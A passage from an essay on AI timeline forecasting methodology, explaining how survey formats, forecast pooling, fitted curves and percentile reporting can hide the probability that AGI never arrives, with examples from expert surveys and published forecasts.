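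As with the fitted results described earlier, the fixed-year answers imply later dates than the fixed-probability ones. The median answer for HLMI reaches 50% at 40 years in the fixed-year framing, compared with 20 years in the fixed-probability framing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

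"Never" could in principle explain the gap. Suppose people have a q of 40% but, when asked for dates, answer as if HLMI were certain to arrive. They would then give dates for G, the distribution given arrival, while those asked for probabilities would give F, which is 60% of G. If G reaches 50% after 20 years, F is 30%, the same as the median answer for 20 years. If G reaches 90% after 50 years, F is 54%, which fits well with the median answer of 50% for 40 years.

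Answers about a more ordinary milestone, machines being able to do the work of a retail salesperson, show that this can't be the whole explanation. Few respondents seem to have thought this milestone impossible, since the median probability for 2073 was 90% and more than a quarter of respondents gave 100%. Yet the gap was still large. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance, whereas about 85% of those asked for a 50% date named 2043 or earlier. The wording must also affect answers in some other way, so an analyst can't use the gap to estimate q.

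AI Impacts ran the fourth edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 respondents and gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. Neither year shows how many respondents doubted that the milestone would ever arrive. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the new results came out, describes the other editions as "very similar" to the 2023 one. If the timing questions were the same, the individual answers will have the same ambiguities.

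### Asking whether, then when

In a two-part question, respondents first give the probability that AI will ever reach the milestone, which determines q. They then give a date, or several percentiles, assuming that it will.

The invented forecaster with a q of 15% and an unconditional median at the end of 2040 would answer 85% to the first part. The answer to the second part is the date by which the forecaster's cumulative probability reaches 42.5%, half of that 85%. If the probability is spread evenly over the 2030s, that date is the end of 2037.

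The format fails if people don't notice the condition in the second part. A forecaster who gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving, then repeats their overall median of 2040 in the second part, will seem to give it a 42.5% chance by 2040 instead of 50%. A third question can catch this mistake by asking for the overall probability by some fixed year. If the forecaster answers "50% by 2040", they have almost certainly ignored the condition, and the person asking can point this out in time for them to correct it.

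The first part also has to be about whether the event ever happens, not whether it happens by a fixed date such as the 2100 cutoff in the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question.

### A range of dates with an open end

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let people spread probability over a range of dates instead of asking for two or three points. If the upper end of the range is open, forecasters can leave some probability beyond the last date. The forecaster with a q of 15% would leave 20% beyond 2100, with 5% for later arrival and 15% for "never", but the platform would store only the 20% total.

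That total is enough for scoring, but much less useful for estimating q. Extending the range to 2200 or 2500 would help, but the platform couldn't extend the old forecasts to match, because it wouldn't know how much of the 20% belonged to the added years.

A closed upper end is worse, because all the probability must fall within the range. If the forecaster's curve stops at 2100 and an analyst rescales it to reach 100% there, the median moves from the end of 2040 to the end of 2036. If the range stops at 2060, the median moves to the end of 2034. The forecaster appears to expect AGI sooner only because the question covers fewer years.

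An open range, like a fitted curve, can also make "never" look like a late date. If someone gave "never" a 60% probability, a platform would place their median after the last date in the range, whatever that date was.

Surveys that ask people to choose one period can fail to separate "never" from the longest period. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. In the figures that Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 25% chose more than 50 years, which may include people who thought it would never happen. The five published figures add up to only 62%, and Michie doesn't explain the rest in his brief account.

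### One forecast in six formats

The loss is easiest to compare when the beliefs stay the same, so the next table shows how the forecaster with a q of 15% would answer in each format at the end of 2026. It assumes that the probability of arrival is spread evenly within each period of the original forecast.

| Format | Answer | What a reader can tell about q |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, with the AI@50 options | "Within 10 years", if choosing the likeliest option | Almost nothing |
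| Years for 10%, 50% and 90%, with "never" boxes | 2028, 2040, never | Between 10% and 50% |
| The same levels, with free entry | 2 years, 14 years, then a huge number or a blank | At best a guess |
| Probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years | 40%, 56%, 74% | At most 26% |
| Whether it will ever happen, then the median if it does | 85%, 2037 | 15% |
| A range to 2100 with an open end | 20% beyond 2100 | At most 20% |

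The single choice does worst, because this forecaster's 15% disappears. The two-part question is the only format that recovers q, but if it asks for only one date, it gives little idea of the spread. Fixed-year probabilities show the next few decades better and don't rely on the forecaster to answer a conditional question correctly.

A survey can easily combine the strengths of these formats by asking for the probability that the milestone is reached by each of three or four fixed years, and then for the probability that it is never reached. This forecaster would answer 40%, 56% and 74% for three fixed years, and 15% for "never". The remaining 11% is the probability that the milestone is reached more than 50 years from now, which none of the six formats records separately.

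## How pooling many forecasts can hide the never probability

An analyst who combines survey answers into one forecast can lose the never probability, even if the survey recorded it for every respondent. Combining forecasts is called pooling, and there are two ways to do it. Vertical pooling takes a date, such as the end of 2040, and averages the probabilities that forecasters give for it. Horizontal pooling takes a probability, such as 50%, and averages the dates at which the forecasters' probabilities reach it. The names refer to the usual graph, with dates along the bottom and probabilities up the side. Either method can use a mean or a median.

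Vertical pooling combines forecasters' probabilities for each date, so it works even when some of them think the milestone may never be reached. Horizontal pooling combines the dates at which forecasters reach a given probability, so it requires a date from every forecaster. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the milestone is ever reached has no date for 90%.

### Three forecasters

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all use the ten-year curve from earlier, so they agree on when AGI will come if it comes at all. They disagree about whether it will come, with ceilings of 100%, 80% and 40%.

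| Years from today | Anna | Ben | Clara | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 37% | 40% |
| 20 | 75% | 60% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| 50 | 97% | 78% | 39% | 71% | 78% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 80% | 40% | 73% | 80% |

The mean curve levels off at 73%, the mean of the three ceilings. Its never probability is 27%, the mean of the individual forecasts' 0%, 20% and 60%. Ben's forecast is in the middle at every date, so the median curve is the same as his and levels off at 80%.

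Anna's median date is 10 years away and Ben's is 14.2, but Clara has no median date, so the three medians can't be averaged. Dropping Clara and averaging the other two gives 12.1 years, which is too early, because the mean of all three curves reaches 50% only after 16.5 years. Samotsvety's mean 90% year has the same problem because it leaves out F1 and F6.

Dropping people who have no median date can also move the result the wrong way. If Clara raised her ceiling from 40% to 51%, she would have a median date, 56.7 years away, and the analyst would include her. The group's mean date would then rise from 12.1 years away to 27, even though the only change was that Clara had become more confident of AGI.

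The mean of the dates is 2.5 years at the 10% level and 23 years at 39%, but there is no mean from 40% upward because Clara has no date there. Horizontal pooling by the mean therefore limits the group's probability that AGI ever arrives to the lowest given by any member. In a group of a hundred, one person certain that AGI is impossible would leave the group with no mean date at any level, but would lower the mean of the probabilities by at most one percentage point.

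Medians avoid this problem. If "never" ranks after every date, the median of the 50% dates is Ben's 14.2 years, which is also when the median curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski relies on this agreement between the median date and the median curve and suspects it is a theorem, but had not found a proof. For an odd number of forecasters, the proof is short. If more than half of them give at least 50% by a given date, then the median probability by that date is at least 50%. More than half of their 50% dates have also come by then, so the median date has come too. The same argument works in reverse and at every other probability level.

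With an even number of forecasts, the vertical and horizontal medians can differ, because the usual median averages the two middle answers. For Anna and Clara alone, the vertical median reaches 50% after 18 years, while the horizontal median has no 50% date. In a survey of several hundred people, the two middle answers are usually close enough that this doesn't matter.

### Adamczewski's choice of method

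AI Impacts pools the forecasts in its surveys by averaging their probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, calls the result a "mixture" distribution. Choosing one respondent at random and then drawing a date from that person's forecast would give the same distribution.

In his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski considered several alternatives. He ruled out averaging the forecast years because a forecast date can't be earlier than the survey but can be any distance after it. A few very late dates therefore dominate the average, and the event appears almost infinitely far away at every probability level.

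The geometric mean of odds is a more serious candidate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. To pool n forecasts, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. Differences between very small probabilities affect this result much more than they affect the ordinary mean. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%.

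The method fails for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which many respondents gave. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and a group with both has no defined result. Rounding also biases the result toward 100%, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.

The geometric method can remove a never probability even when nobody answers 100% for any date, as long as one forecaster has no doubt that AGI will eventually arrive. Anna has no such doubt, so her odds grow without limit and pull the group's odds up with them. The pooled forecast gives AGI an 80% chance within 50 years, 93% within 100 and 99% within 200, although Ben never goes above 80% or Clara above 40%.

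An analyst can prevent this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, a step called winsorizing. But the result then depends on the limit chosen. The three forecasters' pooled ceiling is 74% if answers are capped at 90%, 87% if they are capped at 99%, and 93% if they are capped at 99.9%. Adamczewski considered the choice of limit too subjective for a headline result. He also found that the ordinary mean of the survey's probabilities roughly matched the geometric method with limits of about 10% and 90%. He thought those limits were extreme, since the survey had asked for dates at 10% and 90%.

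That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same answer in both directions, but he said he had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement and called the mean a reasonable option.

He also combined the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour), weighting the two questions equally. He did this partly because readers were choosing between them. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the earlier result, for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

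| Pooled forecast | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier analysis, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier analysis, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The 50% date for occupations in the last row, 2110, comes from Adamczewski's table. His text and Grace and colleagues both give 2116, which is the figure to use.

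The combined 80% date, 2103, is earlier than both groups' own dates, 2110 and 2843, whereas pooling the two groups by the mean would put it between them. In 2110 the earlier curves give 80% for tasks and just under 50% for occupations, so their mean is about 65%. The median can be much higher because it does not depend on how low the sceptics' answers are. Once more than half of the individual curves are close to 100%, the median is too. Adamczewski found that the median began below the mean and later rose above it for each of the six milestones he plotted.

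### Curves that must reach 100%

Before pooling the forecasts, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. A gamma curve always rises to 100%, and because it has only two adjustable numbers, it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, so a five-point error near 99% counted the same as one near 50%.

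Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve could not match all three answers, it tended to match two and miss the third. In the worst cases, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. The gamma curve in the earlier example turned 90% at 150 years into 99.98% in this way. The squared error is only 0.01, but the odds of arrival by then rose from 9:1 to about 7,000:1. His informal check suggested extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

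The same fitting procedure removes "never" even when respondents type "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022, Grace and colleagues converted these answers to the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 they converted them to 100 million years. They report that the exact value made no difference to the 2023 analysis.

Suppose a respondent answers 10 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, and the analyst enters "never" as 100 million years. A gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% after about 105 years and is practically at 100% long before 100 million, so it misses the third answer by ten percentage points. The miss would be the same if the analyst had entered a million years or a billion. No other gamma curve fits the three answers better overall. The fitted curve therefore makes HLMI certain to arrive eventually, even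 though the respondent gave it at least a 10% chance of never arriving.

Few respondents seem to have typed "never". Adamczewski lists a mean of 457,000 years at the 90% level, which four entries of 100 million years would produce among the 875 people given this version of the HLMI question. Four people are 0.5% of that group, whereas 16.5% of the responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey at that level were ticks in a "never" box. The surveys had different respondents and definitions, but the lack of a "never" box in the first probably explains some of the gap.

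Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with what he calls flexible distributions, which pass exactly through all three answers. He also tried other standard curves and a measure of error that is stricter near 0% and 100%. None of these changes moved the pooled result much. He suspects this is because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it.

His finding is reassuring about the next few decades but doesn't settle the matter for high percentiles, because he didn't compare any curve that levels off below 100%. He describes the flexible curves as probability distributions that can have a lower or upper bound. These bounds apply to the date, not the probability, so an upper bound forces the curve to reach 100% by that date. His code, published as *espai* under the username tadamcz, lists five families of curve, none with an option for a never probability.

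The survey didn't ask respondents for q. If it had, an analyst could still have imitated a ceiling by adding a point for each respondent, because the flexible curves can match any number of points. For Ben, this fourth point would have been 80% at a million years.

Pooling doesn't correct the overconfidence that such curves add at late dates. For example, suppose an analyst keeps Anna's curve but has only Ben's and Clara's answers for 10 and 50 years, and fits a log-logistic curve through each person's two answers.

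| Years from today | Mean of the three true curves | Mean after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 20 | 55% | 53% |
| 50 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 73% | 79% |
| 200 | 73% | 84% |

The fitted mean reaches 80% after about 118 years, but the true mean never does. Taking the median doesn't help, because Ben's fitted curve reaches 90% after 128 years and his real forecast never reaches 90%.

The earlier 80% date for occupations, 2843, is similarly doubtful. The fixed-year questions went no further than 50 years ahead, so for about half of the respondents, any probability after 2073 is extrapolated. If the respondents' average never probability was above 20%, their mean forecast never reaches 80% and so has no 80% date.

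### Shared doubt or a split

Two very different groups of forecasters can have the same mean curve. In one group, all ten forecasters give AGI a 70% chance of ever arriving. In the other, seven are certain that it will arrive eventually and three are certain that it won't. If everyone who expects AGI uses the ten-year curve for its timing, the two means are identical at every date.

| | Shared doubt | Split |
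|---|---|---|
| Individual ceilings | Ten at 70% | Seven at 100%, three at 0% |
| Ceiling of the mean curve | 70% | 70% |
| Ceiling of the median curve | 70% | 100% |
| Average never probability after 20 years without AGI | 63% | 30% |

The last row follows from the updating formula. In the first group, everyone raises the probability of "never" from 30% to 63%. In the second, everyone starts at 0% or 100% and stays there, so the average remains 30%.

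An analyst who updates the pooled curve as if it were one person's forecast would get a never probability of 63% for both groups. For the split group, this amounts to giving the disbelievers more weight because their forecasts did better. They were certain that AI would not arrive within 20 years, while the believers gave that a 25% chance. The three disbelievers therefore have a total weight of 3 and the seven believers have 7 × 0.25, or 1.75, so the disbelievers' share is 3/4.75, or 63%.

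The median is a poor summary of a split group. Suppose six of eleven forecasters are certain that the milestone will eventually be reached and five are certain that it never will. The median curve then rises to 100%, but if one of the six switches to "never", it stays at 0% forever. The same switch only lowers the level the mean curve eventually reaches from 55% to 45%. The mean is therefore the better choice for a pooled forecast meant to include "never", although it gives full weight to careless answers of 0% and 100%.

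Neither average shows how much people disagree, so Adamczewski also shades the middle half of the individual curves. In 2103, when his median curve reaches 80%, the shaded band runs from 25% to 100%. The 95% confidence interval in the earlier graphs is much narrower because it measures uncertainty in the mean, and it would shrink as more people answered, even if they disagreed just as much.

His histograms for full automation of labour suggest a split among respondents more than a doubt they all share. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. By 2500 most are close to 100%, but enough remain low to keep the mean far below the median. The answers for HLMI are less skewed and don't form two such clusters at any date.

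Someone in the low cluster for 2100 may still expect full automation by 2300, so the clusters don't show a split over "never". Some of the division may come from the two question formats. Adamczewski allows that, because the answers are so sensitive to wording, a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. Because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, even a histogram for a much later year couldn't show how many respondents think full automation will never come. A survey could show this if it asked respondents for their never probabilities and plotted those in a histogram.

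## How to report percentiles when some of them do not exist

If a forecaster's probability of arrival levels off at 80%, the forecast has no 90th percentile, and the forecaster has to decide what to write in its place. Forecasters commonly use one of five forms, some of which hide the probability of "never" even from careful readers.

The table shows how one forecaster could report the same beliefs in each form at the end of 2026. This forecaster gives "never" a 20% probability and uses the ten-year curve from earlier, so their median arrival date for AGI, given that it arrives, is 10 years away.

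| Form | What the forecaster writes | What a reader can tell about "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional percentiles | 10th: late 2028; 50th: early 2041; 75th: end of 2066; 90th: not reached | Between 10% and 25% |
| Range with an open end | 2041 (80% range: 2028 to after 2050) | At most 50% |
| Percentiles given arrival, with the never probability | 10th: mid-2028; 50th: end of 2036; 90th: early 2060; never: 20% | 20% |
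| Probabilities at fixed dates | 19% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040, 65% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | At most about 20% |
| A single median | 2041 | At most 50% |

Unconditional percentiles show how likely AGI is by a given date with everything taken into account, which is what most people want to know. It is useful to report that the 90th percentile does not exist, but Samotsvety's "N/A" could also mean that the forecaster skipped the question. "Not reached" is clearer, but doctors use the same phrase when a trial has not yet run long enough to show the median survival time, and here no wait would be long enough. "None, because the probability levels off at 80%" avoids both misunderstandings and gives the ceiling.

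A forecaster can also choose percentiles that are more likely to exist, such as the middle half of the forecast, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. American universities often report this range for their students' test scores. Both percentiles exist for almost any forecast with a never probability below 25%. In the example, the range runs from mid-2032 to the end of 2066.

Percentiles given arrival convey the whole forecast when the probability of never is reported with them. Multiplying by the ceiling of 80% turns the 50% chance by the end of 2036 into an overall chance of 40%. But people may quote one part without the other, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. Someone who saw only "90th percentile: 2060" would think this forecaster was 90% sure of AGI by 2060, when the overall probability is 72%.

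Every forecaster can give a probability of AGI by a fixed date, even one who thinks AGI is impossible. These probabilities can still mislead, because readers may take "80% by 2100" to mean that the probability keeps rising well after 2100, even if the forecaster assigns less than one more percentage point to later dates. Adding "80% ever" corrects that impression.

The dates can be ones the audience already uses. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast among US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. A politician could follow this easily. Separating "never" from the 24% for later terms would make it better still.

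Reporting only a median leaves out the most information. Another forecaster might be certain that AGI will arrive and assume a constant hazard, with the same median of early 2041. The two forecasters would give nearly the same chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 19% and 18%, but 75% and 86% by the end of 2066. Only the second would have a 90th percentile, around the end of 2073.

In conversation, people often leave out the word "median" too. Someone with "a two-year timeline" may mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving within two years, or that two years is the average wait in futures where it does arrive. They can't mean the average wait over all futures if they give "never" any probability. The forecaster in the table could truthfully claim a ten-year timeline, using the median given arrival, or a fourteen-year one, using either the unconditional median (14.2 years) or the mean given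 arrival (14.4).

### From "2050" to "after 2050"

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* show how much an open-ended range can cover. Lifland and Jurkovic gave medians and 80% ranges (10th to 90th percentile) for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and included the combined forecast of three professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
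| Model extending the trend in task length | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Model based on a benchmark and the remaining gaps | 2028 (2025 to >2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to >2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to >2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to >2050) |

Lifland's overall range originally ended at 2050, but four days after publication the end became ">2050". A 90th percentile of 2050 leaves a 10% probability for later arrival and "never" combined. With ">2050", a reader knows only that this combined probability is more than 10% and, because the median is 2030, no more than 50%. The 90th percentile could be 2051 or 2200, or it might not exist.

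In May 2025 Lifland revised the benchmark model and gave its range as 2026 to 2095, so the 90th percentile of such a forecast can be decades later than the date in an open bound like April's ">2050". We can't infer from 2095 what ">2050" stood for, because the model had changed.

The open end also makes it hard to compare the models with the overall forecasts, which allow for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. With these adjustments, Lifland's median is 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 from his models. But the 90th percentiles of his benchmark model and his overall forecast are both given as ">2050", so readers can't tell how far apart they are.

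It is also unclear which futures the overall forecasts leave out. Lifland and Jurkovic attached their assumption clause, described earlier, to the opening graph. If the clause also applies to the overall forecasts, those forecasts exclude futures in which a nuclear war ends AI research. If it doesn't, Lifland's ">2050" includes those futures.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project described its "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. In August it acknowledged that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Readers therefore can't safely compare the forecasters' earlier percentiles, even though they all had the same label.

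### Later forecasts, with dates at the upper end

Commenters on the project's January 2026 forecasts gave the 80% ranges for superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. If these figures are right, they are far more informative than ">2050", because they show that the ranges span 168 and 137 years. A finite 90th percentile also means that the probability of "never" is at most 10% under the forecaster's assumptions.

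Nobody has evidence that distinguishes 2195 from 2165, though, and percentiles this late are very sensitive to small changes in the never probability.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives all three percentiles for an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

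| August 2026 forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are little more than two years apart, but the 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Reporting only the medians would make the three forecasters seem to agree much more than they do.

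These forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The project adopted this assumption for all its forecasts in August because it thought this would be more informative than trying to allow for every possible slowdown. The assumption excludes bans and deliberate pauses, but it is less clear whether it also excludes a war or a pandemic.

It also complicates comparisons with earlier figures. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in mid-2028. The move to November 2027 may reflect new evidence, the new assumption or both, depending on what Kokotajlo assumed before.

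Leaving slowdowns out of a forecast is reasonable if readers can adjust for them, and Halstead gives probabilities for enough dates to allow this. His model gave an automated coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. A reader who accepts the reduced figures but thinks there is a 10% chance of a permanent ban starting now can multiply them by 0.9, which gives 54% and 72%.

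| Automated coder by | Halstead, at the fastest feasible pace | With a 10% chance of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 45% |
| January 2030 | 60% | 54% |
| January 2035 | 80% | 72% |
| January 2050 | 90% | 81% |

The median moves from January 2029 to about the middle of that year, and the 90th percentile no longer exists. A reader who expects a temporary pause can't use the same multiplication, because a pause changes the dates the probabilities apply to.

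### Whether the model includes "never"

The August post gives no separate probability for "never", but its model rules out one source of it by assuming that no coding task stays permanently beyond AI's reach. The AI Futures Project uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, and sets the curve's upper limit above 100%. With a limit of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important tasks, which the project considers unrealistic.

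Another part of the model could lead to "never" more indirectly. One of its three methods extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and the project says it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough for an automated coder. If no finite length were enough, the result would depend entirely on the trend. With a constant doubling time, the task length is finite at every date, so the milestone would never arrive. In the accelerating case that Lifland and Jurkovic used in 2025, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the milestone would arrive within four years.

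The forecasters seem to give "never" a very low probability. In January 2026 the project listed among its beliefs that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built". Taken literally, this gives "never" a probability of zero, but it is a summary of their outlook, not a numerical forecast. The August percentiles show only that each forecaster gives "never" at most 10% when progress is as fast as feasible.

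In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) emphasised probabilities by a fixed date. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also thought a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

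Both statements assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies followed that advice, the forecasts would no longer apply. A reader who sees the percentages without the assumption could mistake them for unconditional probabilities. The forecasts also show very little about "never", because the remaining 35–65% covers both "after 2027" and "never".

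### "Not in my lifetime"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids naming a date in a different way. In 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year for 32 years, until he is 95. He labelled each one "by" or "no earlier than" a certain date, or "not in my lifetime".

If his lifetime ends around the same time as his planned reviews, the last label, "not in my lifetime", means "not before about 2050". Like ">2050", it covers both later arrival and "never", but it has no probability attached. Its horizon also depends on who uses it, so a 30-year-old forecaster who chooses this label is making a much stronger claim than a 70-year-old who does.

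In his latest review, Brooks scored seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early and explained why he thought he could already judge them. That left 19 of the original predictions unscored, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime". He had already scored another prediction with that label when the last company developing Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed tube transport system, closed.

His view of Hyperloop may well be right, but the closure shows only that those companies have stopped, not that nobody will build one by 2050. Such a prediction can't be confirmed until the lifetime ends, so a forecaster who wants a score sooner has to judge it early.

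Brooks's newer predictions, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, are more precise. They run up to 1 January 2036, and he points out that they don't cover what happens afterwards. An AI forecaster could be similarly precise by replacing "not in my lifetime" with "less than a 10% chance by 2050", if that is what they mean.

### A minimum for reporting a forecast

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret a timeline forecast:

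- the definition of the milestone;
- the assumption clause, or a statement that there isn't one;
- the probability of arrival by two or three dates;
- the ceiling, or the probability by a horizon date such as 2100;
- a label on every percentile, showing whether it is unconditional or given arrival.

The definition comes first because forecasters often change milestones. Since April 2025, Lifland and his co-authors have changed their headline milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, and then to a superhuman AI researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi notes that people discussing timelines may mean the time until an AI system has a certain ability, until AI has some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster may also give these milestones very different probabilities of "never".

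Probabilities by two or three dates show the forecast's shape whether or not any percentile exists. The dates should include at least one early and one late date, because forecasts with very different ceilings (probabilities that AGI ever arrives) can agree for the first few years. A forecaster who feels unable to judge whether AGI will ever arrive can give a probability by 2100 instead of the ceiling. The remaining probability then covers both arrival after 2100 and "never", and the forecaster should say so.

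Percentiles from a model need a more detailed label. The AI Futures Project distinguishes a model's median date from the date it produces when every input is set to its median. Suppose AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so the model's date with median inputs is two years away. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, so the median total is 11 years.

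The difference is even larger if a slow step never finishes. Each step still has a median of one year, so running the model with median inputs still gives a date two years away. But there is a 64% chance that AGI never arrives, so the forecast has no median. Median inputs can therefore give an early date even when "never" is the most likely result.

The forecaster from the first table could meet all five requirements in a short paragraph:

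> AGI here means AI that can do any mainly non-physical job at least as well as a typical professional. This forecast excludes no possible futures. The chance of AGI is 19% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 65% by the end of 2050. The unconditional median is early 2041. The chance that AGI ever arrives is 80%, so there is no unconditional 90th percentile.

Halstead's August forecast nearly meets this standard. It includes a definition, an assumption and probabilities for several dates, and lacks only the ceiling, which could be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

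### If people remember only one number

One objection to reporting five pieces of information is that almost nobody will remember them. Ord made a similar point about forecasts that give a single year, and the reception of *AI 2027* supports it. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the forecasters had expected fully autonomous coding to be likely by 2027, but the overall medians published with the scenario were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, *AI 2027* added a notice explaining that 2027 had been its writers' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

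Forecasters sometimes encourage this reading. The full title of the November 2026 update says that the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress as AI takes over AI research, looks like it will happen in 2027. It omits the uncertainty and the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also warned against any plan that would fail if the crucial events came later.

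The objection is right about headlines, but a full statement still helps anyone who wants to check or correct them. The AI Futures Project objected when newspapers compared its old modal year with newer medians, but it conceded that the mistake was partly understandable because it had not prominently reported its new mode or its old medians. Better labels might not have prevented the headlines, but they would have made the mistake easier to spot.

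Forecasters can also choose a short summary that loses less information. When someone asked Ord how to explain timelines to people who don't think in probability distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That conveys the range without a percentage. The forecaster in the example could say, "There's an even chance by 2041, and one chance in five that it never comes." Someone with the same curve but a 60% probability of "never" could say, "There's about one chance in four by 2040, but it will probably never come."

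Some listeners will still remember only the year. If they remember 2041, from the first of those sentences, they have the forecaster's unconditional median. If the forecaster had led with 2036, the median given arrival, these listeners would have remembered a date by which the forecaster gives AGI only a 40% chance. Percentiles given arrival are therefore safer in a table, next to the never probability, than in a headline.

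## How to compare forecasters who treat "never" differently

Few published forecasts contain all five of those pieces of information, so a reader usually has to convert at least one forecast to compare two. The best form to convert to is the unconditional probability of arrival by a fixed date, which exists for every forecast. The conversion takes six steps.

1. Compare the definitions of the milestone and note which is easier to meet.
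2. Compare the assumption clauses and list the futures that only one forecaster has set aside.
3. Find each forecast's horizon date, and check whether "given arrival" means arrival at any time or arrival by that date.
4. Find each forecaster's never probability, q, or the range it must lie in.
5. Convert both forecasts to unconditional probabilities at the same two or three dates.
6. State which parts of either forecast you could not convert.

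A forecaster's probability of arrival by any given date sets an upper limit on q, the probability of "never", so a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of arrival by some year has a q of at most 25%. If a forecast is conditional on arrival by a horizon date, the reader should multiply it by the probability of arrival by that date instead of by 1 − q, and the result is valid only up to that date.

When a forecast includes an assumption clause, a reader can often find only a range for the overall probability. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, assuming no major disruption to science. Suppose a reader thinks a permanent stop has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, regardless of the pace of AI research. The chance of no stop between the survey and the end of 2047 is about 89%. A stop prevents HLMI only if HLMI would have arrived after it, so the reader's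 overall probability of HLMI by 2047 is between 44% and 50%.

Some predictions can't be converted. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his twelve-month predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score that prediction, objects that it has no definition. It also has no probability. Benaich scored his ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, so he probably doesn't mean that AGI in 2027 is nearly certain, but a reader can't tell what probability he would give it.

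### Converting the LEAP survey

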